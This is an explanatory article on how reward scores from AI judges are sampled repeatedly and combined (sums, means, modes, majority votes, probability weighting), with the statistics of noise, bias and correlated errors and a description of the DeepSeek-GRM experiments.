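# Sampling and aggregating several reward judgments from an AI judge

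## How a model's reward judgments are sampled and combined

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers use the scores to train the language model, pick the best of several responses, or evaluate the model. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model toward answers that people prefer. People can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect a limited set of human comparisons, train a reward model to predict them, and then use its scores in place of human opinions. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, call such a model "a proxy for human preferences".

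Many reward models today are language models that write an assessment and end with a score, such as 7 out of 10. A language model that grades responses is called a judge, whether it was specially trained or only prompted. A judge produces its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Because of this randomness, the same judge may give the same response a 7 on one run and a 5 on the next.

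A single score is a weak basis for a decision. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI judge checks a wrong solution to a problem about the equation of a line. The judge writes out its reasoning and then answers whether the solution is correct. In the check printed in the paper, the judge finds the mistake and answers "No". But the average probability of "Yes" across all the sampled checks, 32 by default, was 0.438. That is the average you would get if 14 of the 32 checks had accepted the wrong solution, so a judge sampled only once could easily have accepted it.

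Single scores are also coarse. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score four candidate responses to each of 1,753 queries on a scale of 1 to 10, and counted 353 ties. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and is meant to give one fixed judgment, does not make the scores any finer. It also commits the judge to one line of reasoning, which may be bad.

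An AI judge can be run several times on the same input and the results combined. Each complete run is a sample, and k is the number of samples. The combined score may come closer to the judge's own consensus, the verdict it would reach with unlimited samples, without coming closer to the correct judgment, because the consensus includes the judge's biases.

### Which reward models vary from run to run

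Repeated sampling can only help if the repeats differ, and for the oldest kind of reward model they don't. A scalar (or discriminative) reward model writes nothing. As *RRC* (2026) describes the design, the prompt and the response go through the network together, and a final linear layer turns the network's internal representation of them into one number. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, write as

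$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the choices that human annotators made. Scoring a response involves no randomness, so 32 runs all give the same score.

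A generative reward model returns only text, and a small program reads the score from it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the DeepSeek-GRM judges, classifies reward models by their output. A scalar model returns a number S, a generative model returns a written critique C, and a semi-scalar model returns both.

The Critique-out-Loud model is a typical example of the semi-scalar design. It first samples a critique of the response, then a separate output layer, the reward head, computes a number from the prompt, the response and the critique. Because the critique varies between runs, the number can too, so Ankner and colleagues average it over several critiques. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better one is known, averaging added at most 0.70 percentage points for a model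 with 8 billion parameters and 0.49 for one with 70 billion. Writing a critique had already added 4.65 and 5.84 points across the whole benchmark, so nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique. Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain from averaging to the reward head, whose output barely changes even when the critique changes a lot. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) still uses the design, combining a generator that samples a chain of reasoning with a scalar model that uses that reasoning to score the responses.

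The categories overlap somewhat. The judge in *Generative Verifiers* writes text, but Liu and colleagues classify it as semi-scalar because its score is the probability of the token "Yes".

Variation between samples also doesn't guarantee that voting will help. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) includes a test of a judge trained to give only a verdict, with no written reasoning. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, it was right 67.21% of the time with one vote, 67.43% with five and 67.56% with nine. On a set about following precise instructions, accuracy rose from 35.94% with one vote to 41.56% with five, then stopped rising. The mostly flat results make sense because all the randomness in a judge that writes only its verdict is in a single token. The majority of many draws converges on the most probable token, which greedy decoding returns in one run. A judge that reasons in writing can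 take a different route each time and catch a different flaw, so a vote can combine what the separate runs found.

### What one sample contains

A pointwise judgment scores each response separately, while a pairwise judgment only indicates which of two responses is better. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise models when each candidate needs a specific score, and pairwise models when relative differences matter more than absolute scores.

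The standard pairwise prompt, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the judge to compare two answers, explain itself briefly, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. A pairwise judge cannot rate a single response on its own. Pairwise judging also takes much more computation when there are many responses because, as *RewardAnything* (2025) points out, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, while the number of pointwise scores grows in proportion to it. Sixteen responses take 16 pointwise scores or 120 pairwise comparisons. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, run each comparison in both orders to offset position bias, the tendency to favor a response because of where it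 appears, and this doubles the number of comparisons.

Researchers call two different procedures "pointwise", and the difference matters for sampling. In DeepSeek-GRM, the judge receives the query and all the responses in one context, writes one critique, and scores each response from 1 to 10. Lail sends each response in a separate call, so the judge never sees the other responses. The ratings protocol of *RewardBench 2* (2025), the benchmark that Lail uses, works the same way.

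When the judge scores all the responses in one shared context, each sample is a whole set of scores produced under the same criteria. If the judge happens to be strict in one sample, every score drops together and the ranking stays the same. With separate calls, the judge may score one response strictly and another leniently, so the gap between their scores includes the noise of both. However, separate calls prevent a response's score from depending on the other responses or on its place in the list. Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses before each joint sample, which spreads any position effect across the responses as k grows, but a score can still depend on the other responses in the list. Four responses at k = 8 take 32 separate judgments or 8 longer joint ones, although Lail cut the cost of the separate judgments by requesting all eight completions for a response in a single call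 and paying for the input only once.

A third arrangement is to have the judge rank a list, and the output can be mistaken for pointwise scores. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, one method has the judge rank four shuffled responses from best to worst, then converts the order into 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. These points record only the order, so the top two responses get 4 and 3 whether they are nearly equal or far apart in quality.

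### Rules for combining the samples

Write S with the subscripts i and j for the score that response i receives in sample j. The simplest rule adds up the scores:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

This is what "voting" means in DeepSeek-GRM. Lail takes the mean instead:

$$\bar{S}_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

The mean is the sum divided by k, so the mean and the sum rank responses identically as long as every response has the same number of scores. But judges sometimes fail to give a readable number, and a response with seven scores would then rank below an equally good one with eight if ranked by sum. Lail retries failed replies, up to three attempts. *RMGAP* enters a 5 after three failed attempts, which keeps the count equal but adds a score the judge didn't give.

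Pairwise verdicts have no numbers to add, so the usual rule is the majority vote. If the verdict of sample j is the response ŷ with subscript j, the winner is the response with the most verdicts:

$$\hat{y}^* = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_j = y)$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Mahan and colleagues report results for all their generative judges this way, with 32 votes. Liu and colleagues object that such a vote loses fine differences, because each sample picks a winner without recording the margin. Keeping the vote count recovers part of this information. Mahan and colleagues note that the share of votes can estimate the preference probability p, and inverting the Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward of log(p/(1−p)) relative to the other response. With 24 votes out of 32, p is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.1. With 32 out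 of 32, the reward is infinite, so a trainer who used raw counts would need to cap it.

Pointwise scores also allow a kind of majority vote, which takes each response's most frequent score (the mode). The mode can tie when the mean does not. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two stories are graded from 1 to 5, and the most likely score is 5 for both, but the means are 3.84 and 3.31. In their experiments the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, and ties explain most of the gap. With GPT-4o as the judge and no written reasoning, the mode tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was higher for the better response in 72% of those ties. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the mode tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean was higher for the better response in 69% of those ties. Wang and colleagues computed both the mean and the mode from the judge's token probabilities, not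 from repeated runs.

Those token probabilities are the basis of the last rule. At the point where a judge is about to write its score, the model assigns a probability to each possible number. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, a method for grading machine-written summaries and dialogue, weight every score s by its probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s} p(s) \cdot s$$

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) grades responses from 0 to 100 in this way. In its worked example, the judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, which gives a weighted score of 34. If the judge writes only the number, the mean of many samples would approach the same value, but the weighted score takes only one run.

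For a judge that reasons first, the shortcut captures much less. The probabilities then depend on the one chain of reasoning that came before them, and they tend to bunch up. With GPT-4o as a pointwise judge on RewardBench, Wang and colleagues measured an average spread (standard deviation) of 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Most of the judge's uncertainty now lies between one chain of reasoning and the next, where a single run can't show it. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas. They sample K written checks of a solution and average the probability of "Yes" that follows each one:

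$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

where v with the subscript i is the i-th check. They call this majority voting. It is really an average, and a run that ends 55% sure counts for 0.55 of a vote.

### A small example

Suppose a judge scores two responses together in one context, five times over.

| Response | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Sum | Mean | Most frequent score |
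|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 6.0 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 33 | 6.6 | 6 |

After one sample, responses A and B tie at 7. After five, the result depends on how the scores are combined. B has the higher sum, 33 to 30, and therefore the higher mean. A has the higher most frequent score, 7 to 6. Treating each sample as a pairwise comparison and counting wins gives a tie, because A wins samples 2 and 3 and B wins samples 4 and 5.

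The mean and the mode disagree because the mode ignores A's two low scores. Those scores should count if the two runs caught a real flaw that the other three missed, but not if they misread the response, and the scores alone don't show which happened. There is slight evidence for counting low scores, and so against using the mode. When Wang and colleagues penalized responses for the downward spread of their scores, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.0% to 88.4% with GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% with Llama-3.1-8B.

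### How summing stretches the scale

Summing scores makes ties rarer because the sum can take more values than a single score. The sum of k scores from 1 to 10 can be any whole number from k to 10k, which gives 9k + 1 possible values. That is 10 values for one sample, 73 for eight and 289 for thirty-two. In the DeepSeek-GRM paper, Liu and colleagues describe this as expanding the reward space k times, which is roughly right; the exact factor is 7.3 at k = 8 and 28.9 at k = 32. In Lail's test, the 353 ties fell to 77 with eight samples.

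A judge may not use all of these possible values. If it gives two responses a 7 in every one of eight runs, both total 56. The extra resolution comes entirely from disagreement between runs. If a response deserves something between a 6 and a 7, and the judge gives it a 7 in a quarter of its runs, the sum will reflect that fraction. This helps only to the extent that the frequency of each score tracks the response's quality.

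Wang and colleagues tested a finer scoring scale, moving from 9 points to 99. With GPT-4o, taking the mode of the judge's scores produced ties on 20% of pairs, up from 17%. Taking the mean, rounded to a whole number, cut ties from 16% to 3%. The finer scale therefore helped only the rule that uses the whole distribution of scores rather than just its peak.

### Where the method came from

Methods that combine several sampled judgments descend from an earlier method that combined sampled answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason through the same question many times, discarded the reasoning, and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with 40 samples. They hypothesized that correct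 lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

That is plausible for a math problem, where errors can be spread across many different wrong numbers. It applies less well to judges. A judge that must pick A or B has only one way to be wrong, so all its mistakes give the same verdict. If it is wrong in most of its runs, adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely to win. Voting can still help on two-way questions. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised the same PaLM model's accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%, a much smaller gain than on GSM8K.

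Repeated scoring arrived the next year, partly as a workaround. In *G-Eval*, Liu and colleagues noticed that judges mostly gave whole numbers, often the same one (3 on a 1-to-5 scale, for instance), and wanted to weight the scores by token probability. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so they ran it 20 times at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each score to estimate its probability. Spearman correlation with human ratings, a measure of how well two rankings agree, rose slightly on a summarization benchmark, from 0.502 to 0.514.

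Work in 2024 combined the two lines of research. In August, Zhang and colleagues published a method that averages over written checks of math solutions, and Ankner and colleagues published one that averages over critiques of chat responses. Mahan and colleagues followed in October with their 32-vote pairwise judge. All three groups cite self-consistency, or its kind of majority voting, as the source of the idea, which they applied to grading answers instead of producing them.

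Many of these experiments sample at two stages, which are easy to confuse. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N candidate responses, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one after judging each candidate k times. With 32 candidate solutions and 32 written checks of each, a judge writes 1,024 checks for one math problem. Raising N improves the odds that the pool contains a good response, while raising k makes the ranking of that pool more stable but can't add a correct solution that the generator never produced. Both require more computation when the model is in use, and both can raise the final success rate, so a success rate reported for best-of-N with voting combines their effects. Zhang and colleagues separate them by giving every reward model in a comparison the same generated solutions, so that any difference in the number of problems solved comes from the judging.

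## What theory predicts about averaging noise and bias

Averaging several scores from one judge reduces the error that varies from run to run, but not the error that is the same in every run. How much averaging helps depends on the size of each.

### The error of an average score

Suppose a response has a true quality q on the judge's scale, for instance the score that a careful panel of experts would settle on. The judge's score in sample j is then

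$$S_j = q + b + \varepsilon_j$$

Here b is the systematic bias, the amount by which the judge's average over unlimited samples misses q. The sampling noise ε averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The mean of k samples is q + b + ε̄, where ε̄ is the mean of the k noise terms, so its squared error is

$$(b+\bar{\varepsilon})^2 = b^2 + 2b\bar{\varepsilon} + \bar{\varepsilon}^2$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. If the samples are independent, the last term averages to σ²/k, since the mean of k independent draws has one k-th of the variance of a single draw. That leaves

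$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

If a judge scores a response half a point too high on average (b = 0.5), with noise of standard deviation σ = 1.2, the root mean squared error (a measure of the typical miss) falls from 1.30 with one sample to 0.66 with eight and 0.54 with 32. It never falls below 0.5, because averaging doesn't reduce bias. The squared bias, b², equals the variance of the averaged noise, σ²/k, when k = σ²/b², which is about six samples here. With more samples than that, most of the squared error is bias.

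*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, offers a rough comparison of noise and bias in practice. When one judge graded the same output ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. When three different judges graded the same output, the standard deviation between them was 0.100 to 0.221. The judges disagree too much to all be right, so at least some have a bias larger than their noise. The comparison may still understate the bias, because it can't detect an error that all three judges share.

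### Ranking two responses

Developers mostly use scores to compare responses, and a judge's bias can change the order of two responses only if it shifts their scores by different amounts. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and grade one another's answers. Gemini 3 Flash gave its own answers an average of 9.88 out of 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 8.68, but both judges ranked them first. Qwen 2.5 7B, however, tied its own answers for first place, while the other four judges all ranked them last.

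Let Δ be the expected gap between the better response and the worse one: the true difference in quality plus the difference in bias. If the noise is normal and independent, the difference between the two mean scores has standard deviation σ√(2/k), and the better response wins with probability

$$P(\text{better response wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{k}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose that one response is truly half a point better. If the judge's biases on the two responses are equal, Δ is 0.5. If the judge favors the worse response by 0.7 points, perhaps because it is longer, Δ is −0.2. With σ = 1.2 as before, the results are:

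| Samples | Typical error of one response's mean score (b = 0.5) | Better response wins, Δ = 0.5 | Better response wins, Δ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 62% | 45% |
| 8 | 0.66 | 80% | 37% |
| 32 | 0.54 | 95% | 25% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |

In the last column, every extra sample makes the result worse because the judge favors the wrong response on average. A single sample is right 45% of the time only because the noise often outweighs the bias.

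The formula applies when the judge scores each response in a separate call. Scoring both responses in one context cancels any noise that the two scores share. If half of the noise variance is shared, eight samples pick the better response 88% of the time instead of 80% when Δ is 0.5. When Δ is −0.2, the same reduction in noise lowers the chance of picking the better response from 37% to 32%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

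A pairwise verdict is either right or wrong, and Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes how majority voting combines such verdicts. The theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter picks it with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the votes are independent. Under these assumptions, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely, and with enough voters it becomes almost certain. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 78.4%. With nine such voters, the probability rises to 90.1%.

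By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p as the group grows, so the majority in a large enough group is almost always right if p is above one half and almost always wrong if p is below it. At p = 0.4, a majority of three voters is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 26.7% of the time.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, derived a bound on how fast this happens. Applied to two verdicts that a judge gives with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the more common one first, the chance that N votes fail to elect the more common verdict is at most

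$$e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2}$$

If a judge picks A in 90% of its runs, eight votes are enough to elect A with 95% probability. If it picks A in only 60% of its runs, the bound requires 149 votes, but the bound is loose and about 65 are enough. These vote counts are the same whether A is the better or worse response.

### Why independent runs make correlated errors

Running a judge several times, with no run receiving another's output, does not guarantee that the runs meet Condorcet's independence condition. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes inferring independence from a lack of mutual influence as a tempting mistake. Voters who never influence one another can still share evidence, concepts or a noisy room, and these common causes tend to make them right or wrong together. Repeated runs of one judge have far more in common than human jurors do, since they use the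 same model and prompt to judge the same responses.

For any one item, the runs really are independent draws. The judge has some fixed probability θ of being right about that item, and each run is a new draw with that probability. But θ differs between items. If a run gets an item wrong, the item is probably a hard one for this judge, so the next run will probably get it wrong too. Across a whole set of items, the correlation between the errors of two runs is

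$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the average of θ.

A judge might be right in 90% of its runs on three quarters of the items and in 10% on the rest. Its average accuracy is 70%, the same as that of the voters above, but ρ is 0.57. Three votes raise its accuracy to 73.6% instead of 78.4%, and no number of votes can raise it above 75%. On the hard quarter of the items, three votes lower its accuracy from 10% to 2.8%.

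Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured both kinds of correlation in a small Llama model's answers to 500 math problems, using five sessions of 256 answers per problem. Within a problem, the correlation was about 0.0007, so rerunning the model barely changed its success rate. Pooled across problems, the correlation was 0.40, and nearly all of it came from differences in difficulty. The study sampled answers rather than judgments, but a judge's verdicts are repeatedly sampled in the same way.

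*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) analyzes how such correlation affects a jury. In one example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, and every juror finds the evidence convincing. The paper distinguishes the "ideal" vote, which is the best possible reading of the evidence, from the "correct" vote, which matches what really happened. It assumes that each juror is more likely than not to give the ideal vote, and that the jurors are independent only once the evidence is fixed. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal vote approaches 1, but the probability that the majority is correct approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

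A judge's consensus can similarly differ from the correct verdict, but a judge is in a weaker position than this jury. Dietrich and List assume that jurors lean toward the best reading of the evidence, and nothing guarantees that a judge's consensus is that reading. Even with all the information it needs, a judge can pick the wrong response in most runs because it is biased toward long answers or can't follow a proof.

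The share of items on which the judge is usually wrong limits the accuracy of a large vote, and correlation alone doesn't determine that share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for any group of solvers with a shared source of error. If the shared source never pushes accuracy below one half, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly. For example, a judge that is right 95% of the time on some items and 60% on the others makes correlated errors, but enough votes would get every item right.

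A judge that is better than chance overall can become less accurate with majority voting. Suppose it is always right on 40% of the items and right in 40% of its runs on the other 60%. A single vote is correct 64% of the time, a majority vote of three 61%, and a majority vote of nine 56%, with accuracy approaching 40% as more votes are added. Berg (1996), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting*, found that a larger group isn't guaranteed to do better when the dependence between votes is fairly strong. According to *Jury Theorems*, voting can't reduce accuracy in this way if accuracy on an item exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The judge in this example fails that condition because its accuracy is just below one half on many items and just above one half on none.

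A vote among many possible answers can pick the correct one without a majority, which a two-way vote requires. In Bay and Yearick's data, the correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems but had a majority on only 20%.

### The beta-binomial model

To predict how much voting will help, one needs to know how θ varies between items. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The judge's single-vote accuracy p and its error correlation ρ are enough to specify it:

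$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho}-1, \qquad \alpha = ps, \qquad \beta = (1-p)s$$

The number of correct votes out of k then follows a beta-binomial distribution. For odd k, the probability of a correct majority is

$$P(\text{correct majority}) = \sum_{m=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{m}\,\frac{B(\alpha+m,\;\beta+k-m)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. With three votes, this is just the average of 3θ² − 2θ³ over the items. Take p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. Then s is 4, α is 2.8 and β is 1.2. The average of θ² is 0.532 and the average of θ³ is 0.4256, so the accuracy is 3 × 0.532 − 2 × 0.4256, or 74.5%. Other cases with p = 0.7 come out as follows:

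| Votes | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.5% | 70.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 78.4% | 70.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

At ρ = 0.2, nine votes are only as good as three independent ones. At ρ = 0.7, voting is nearly useless because the judge almost always repeats its first verdict.

Yang and colleagues compared the beta-binomial model's predictions with the actual accuracy of juries made up of repeated runs of one judge. On two sets of pairwise comparisons, LLMBar and PandaLM, the model's median errors were 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 for predictions that assumed independence. The model fit well, but the test was fairly easy because they estimated ρ from the juries' own votes. The estimates were often above 0.6.

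The model's assumptions also make it somewhat optimistic. Whenever p is above one half, a beta distribution meets the condition from *Jury Theorems*, so the predicted accuracy never falls as votes are added. The model therefore can't represent the judge described above, whose accuracy fell from 64% to 40%. Anyone who relies on the formula should check how many items have θ just below one half.

Correlation also gives a simpler figure, the effective number of votes:

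$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of votes never exceeds 1/ρ, however large k gets. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand votes are worth fewer than ten independent ones. Bay and Yearick point out that the formula describes how precisely repeated runs measure average accuracy over a set of items, and that the accuracy of a vote has a separate limit. A low effective number is a reason to test the judge on more items, but it doesn't show whether the majority verdict on any one item is right.

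In principle, a more sophisticated rule could do better than the majority. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case with many different judges where each judge's vote is a coin flip on its own, but the judges agree strongly when the true label is 1 and not when it is 0. A rule that treats the votes as independent gets no information from them, while a rule that uses the strength of the agreement becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows. With repeated runs of one judge, the only information in a set of pairwise votes is the count. A better rule would need labeled examples showing, say, that 30 votes out of 32 for a much longer response are usually a mistake.

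Labeled examples can also help when false acceptances and false rejections aren't equally harmful. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of dependence to the votes of 28 language models and uses it to choose how many votes to require for acceptance. Requiring more than a bare majority prevents some false acceptances but causes more false rejections, and it doesn't make the judges better at distinguishing what should be accepted from what should be rejected.

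### Two meanings of "reduces bias"

In all of these calculations, averaging cancels only what varies between samples. The claim that voting "reduces bias" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that voting dilutes the quirks of single runs, such as giving too much weight to tone or misreading a sentence, and averaging should help with those. It may also mean that voting corrects a preference the judge shows in nearly every run, such as favoring long answers, which averaging can't do.

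Liu and colleagues group noise and bias together when they explain why DeepSeek-GRM needs more than plain voting. They write that some of the judge's critiques may be "biased or low-quality due to randomness or model limitations". Drawing more samples reduces the effects of randomness, but a limitation of the model recurs in every batch of samples, so voting preserves it.

A developer can sometimes turn a bias into noise by varying its cause. Suppose a judge has a position bias that adds 0.6 points to whichever response comes first. If the order is fixed, the same response gains 0.6 in every run, and averaging doesn't remove it. If the order is random in each run, the gap between the responses shifts by +0.6 in about half the runs and by −0.6 in the others. The shift is then zero in expectation, and it adds 0.36/k to the variance of the mean gap over k runs. Length bias is harder to treat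 this way, because a long response is long in every run.

Noise can also create bias because the scale has a minimum and a maximum. If a response deserves a 10 out of 10, a noisy judge can err only downward, so its average score will be below 10 however many samples it gives. At the bottom of the scale, errors can only go upward. Averaging doesn't remove this bias toward the middle, which can make an excellent response look closer to a good one than it is.

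### Do many samples represent many viewpoints?

Liu and colleagues suggest a more ambitious reason why voting might help. In each run, DeepSeek-GRM writes its own grading criteria, called principles, and then scores the responses against them. They argue that if each principle stands for a perspective from which someone might judge, a larger number of principles "may reflect the real distribution more accurately".

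The argument is partly right. One run uses only a few of the criteria that the judge is inclined to use, and many runs cover more of them. But the samples come from the judge's distribution of criteria, so taking more of them gives a better picture of people's views only if people's criteria follow the same distribution.

The limited evidence suggests that models' distributions are much too narrow. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 2,000 scenarios in which a user asks for advice on a choice between two actions. They asked ten people which action they preferred in each scenario and sampled 20 responses from each of 25 models. Where the people split about evenly, an average of more than 91% of a model's samples recommended the same action. Combining different models added only a little variety. In single responses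 from ten models of different families, agreement never fell below 83%. A judge writing grading criteria might vary more than a model giving advice, but it would have to vary much more to match people.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found a similar gap with questions from the World Values Survey. The entropy of people's answers, a measure of how spread out they were, averaged 0.766, while the entropy of three models' probabilities for their own answers averaged between 0.17 and 0.51. When the same models wrote out the percentage of people who would choose each answer, the entropy was 0.83 to 0.87, slightly too high but much closer to the human figure. If a developer wants to know how people would divide over a response, asking the judge to estimate the split may work better than sampling its own opinion many times.

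*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models repeat themselves and resemble one another, even on open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute that evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), partly because it has no human baseline. They also show that changing the prompt reliably makes responses more diverse, so a different prompt could get a judge to use a wider range of criteria. For the viewpoint argument to work, though, the criteria would also have to appear about as often as people hold them.

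Liu and colleagues' own preliminary experiment also fits the argument badly. Judges scored responses with no principles, with principles they wrote themselves, and with principles written by GPT-4o and kept only if they had led to the correct result. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own and 77.8% with the filtered ones. Gemma-2-27B's accuracy rose more, from 59.1% to 64.0% and then 68.0%, but its own principles didn't help on a set about following precise instructions. The filter used the correct answers, so the filtered principles may have revealed some of them. Still, filtering makes sense only if some principles are mistakes. The same is true of the meta reward model that Liu and colleagues train to rate DeepSeek-GRM's samples so that weak ones can be left out of the vote. If every sample were a legitimate viewpoint,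 dropping the unpopular or odd ones would distort the distribution that the vote is supposed to reflect.

Even with a perfectly representative set of viewpoints, summing their ratings would lose most of the information in them. A response rated 6 from every viewpoint gets the same total as one rated 10 from half of them and 2 from the other half.

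## The DeepSeek-GRM experiments on summing sampled rewards

Liu and colleagues at the AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published their study of DeepSeek-GRM in April 2025. They wanted one reward model that could judge all kinds of requests and become more accurate when developers spent more computation on running it. The other judges they tested gained little from repeated sampling, so they trained one to benefit more from it. They built the main version, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, from Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

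Summing 32 samples raised the judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 67.9% to 71.0%. But a single run with greedy decoding reached 69.9%, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy lost to random sampling.

### A judge that writes its own criteria

The prompt for DeepSeek-GRM lists a few general criteria, such as following instructions and being useful, and tells the judge to add criteria that suit the query and give each one a weight. The judge applies these principles in its critique and then scores each response from 1 to 10. If J stands for the judge, x for the query, {y} for the responses, {p} for the principles and C for the critique, the two steps are

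$$\{p\} \sim J(x, \{y\}), \qquad C \sim J(x, \{y\}, \{p\})$$

The same model does both steps in a single run. The weights guide what the judge writes, but no program calculates the scores from them.

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of vaccines for a seven-year-old. One response is simple but contains a small mistake, and the other is accurate but full of long words. The judge might score them 8 and 6 in a run that gives most weight to simple language, and 5 and 8 in one that favors accuracy. Scores can also differ between runs with the same principles, because the judge may detect the mistake in one run and miss it in another.

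In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) measured these two kinds of variation in a later and much smaller judge, which writes its criteria from the query alone and scores each response from 0 to 10. The variance of four sampled scores averaged 0.181 when they shared one set of criteria and 0.441 when the judge wrote new criteria for each score, so more than half of the variation in the second case came from the criteria. Some of that variation is harmless, since criteria that make the judge stricter toward every response don't change the ranking.

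### Training the judge to rank correctly

Liu and colleagues call their training method self-principled critique tuning. It has two stages, rejective fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Rejective fine-tuning teaches the judge the format and shows it examples of successful judgments. Liu and colleagues took queries whose best response they knew, sampled several judgments of each, and kept a judgment only if it scored the best response above all the others. They also dropped any query that the model judged correctly every time, because it was too easy to be useful.

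For some queries the model rarely produced a correct judgment, so Liu and colleagues also used hinted sampling, which reveals the right choice in the prompt. The hint produced more correct judgments, but the model sometimes reached them without a thorough critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The unhinted examples seem to have been more valuable. The fine-tuned judge scored 68.8% with greedy decoding, compared with 68.0% when trained without the hinted examples and 67.4% without the unhinted ones. Leaving out the ordinary instruction-following data that was mixed in had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 63.3%.

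In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge writes its own principles and critiques for about 237,000 examples and receives a reward for each judgment:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the best response gets the highest score, with no tie} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

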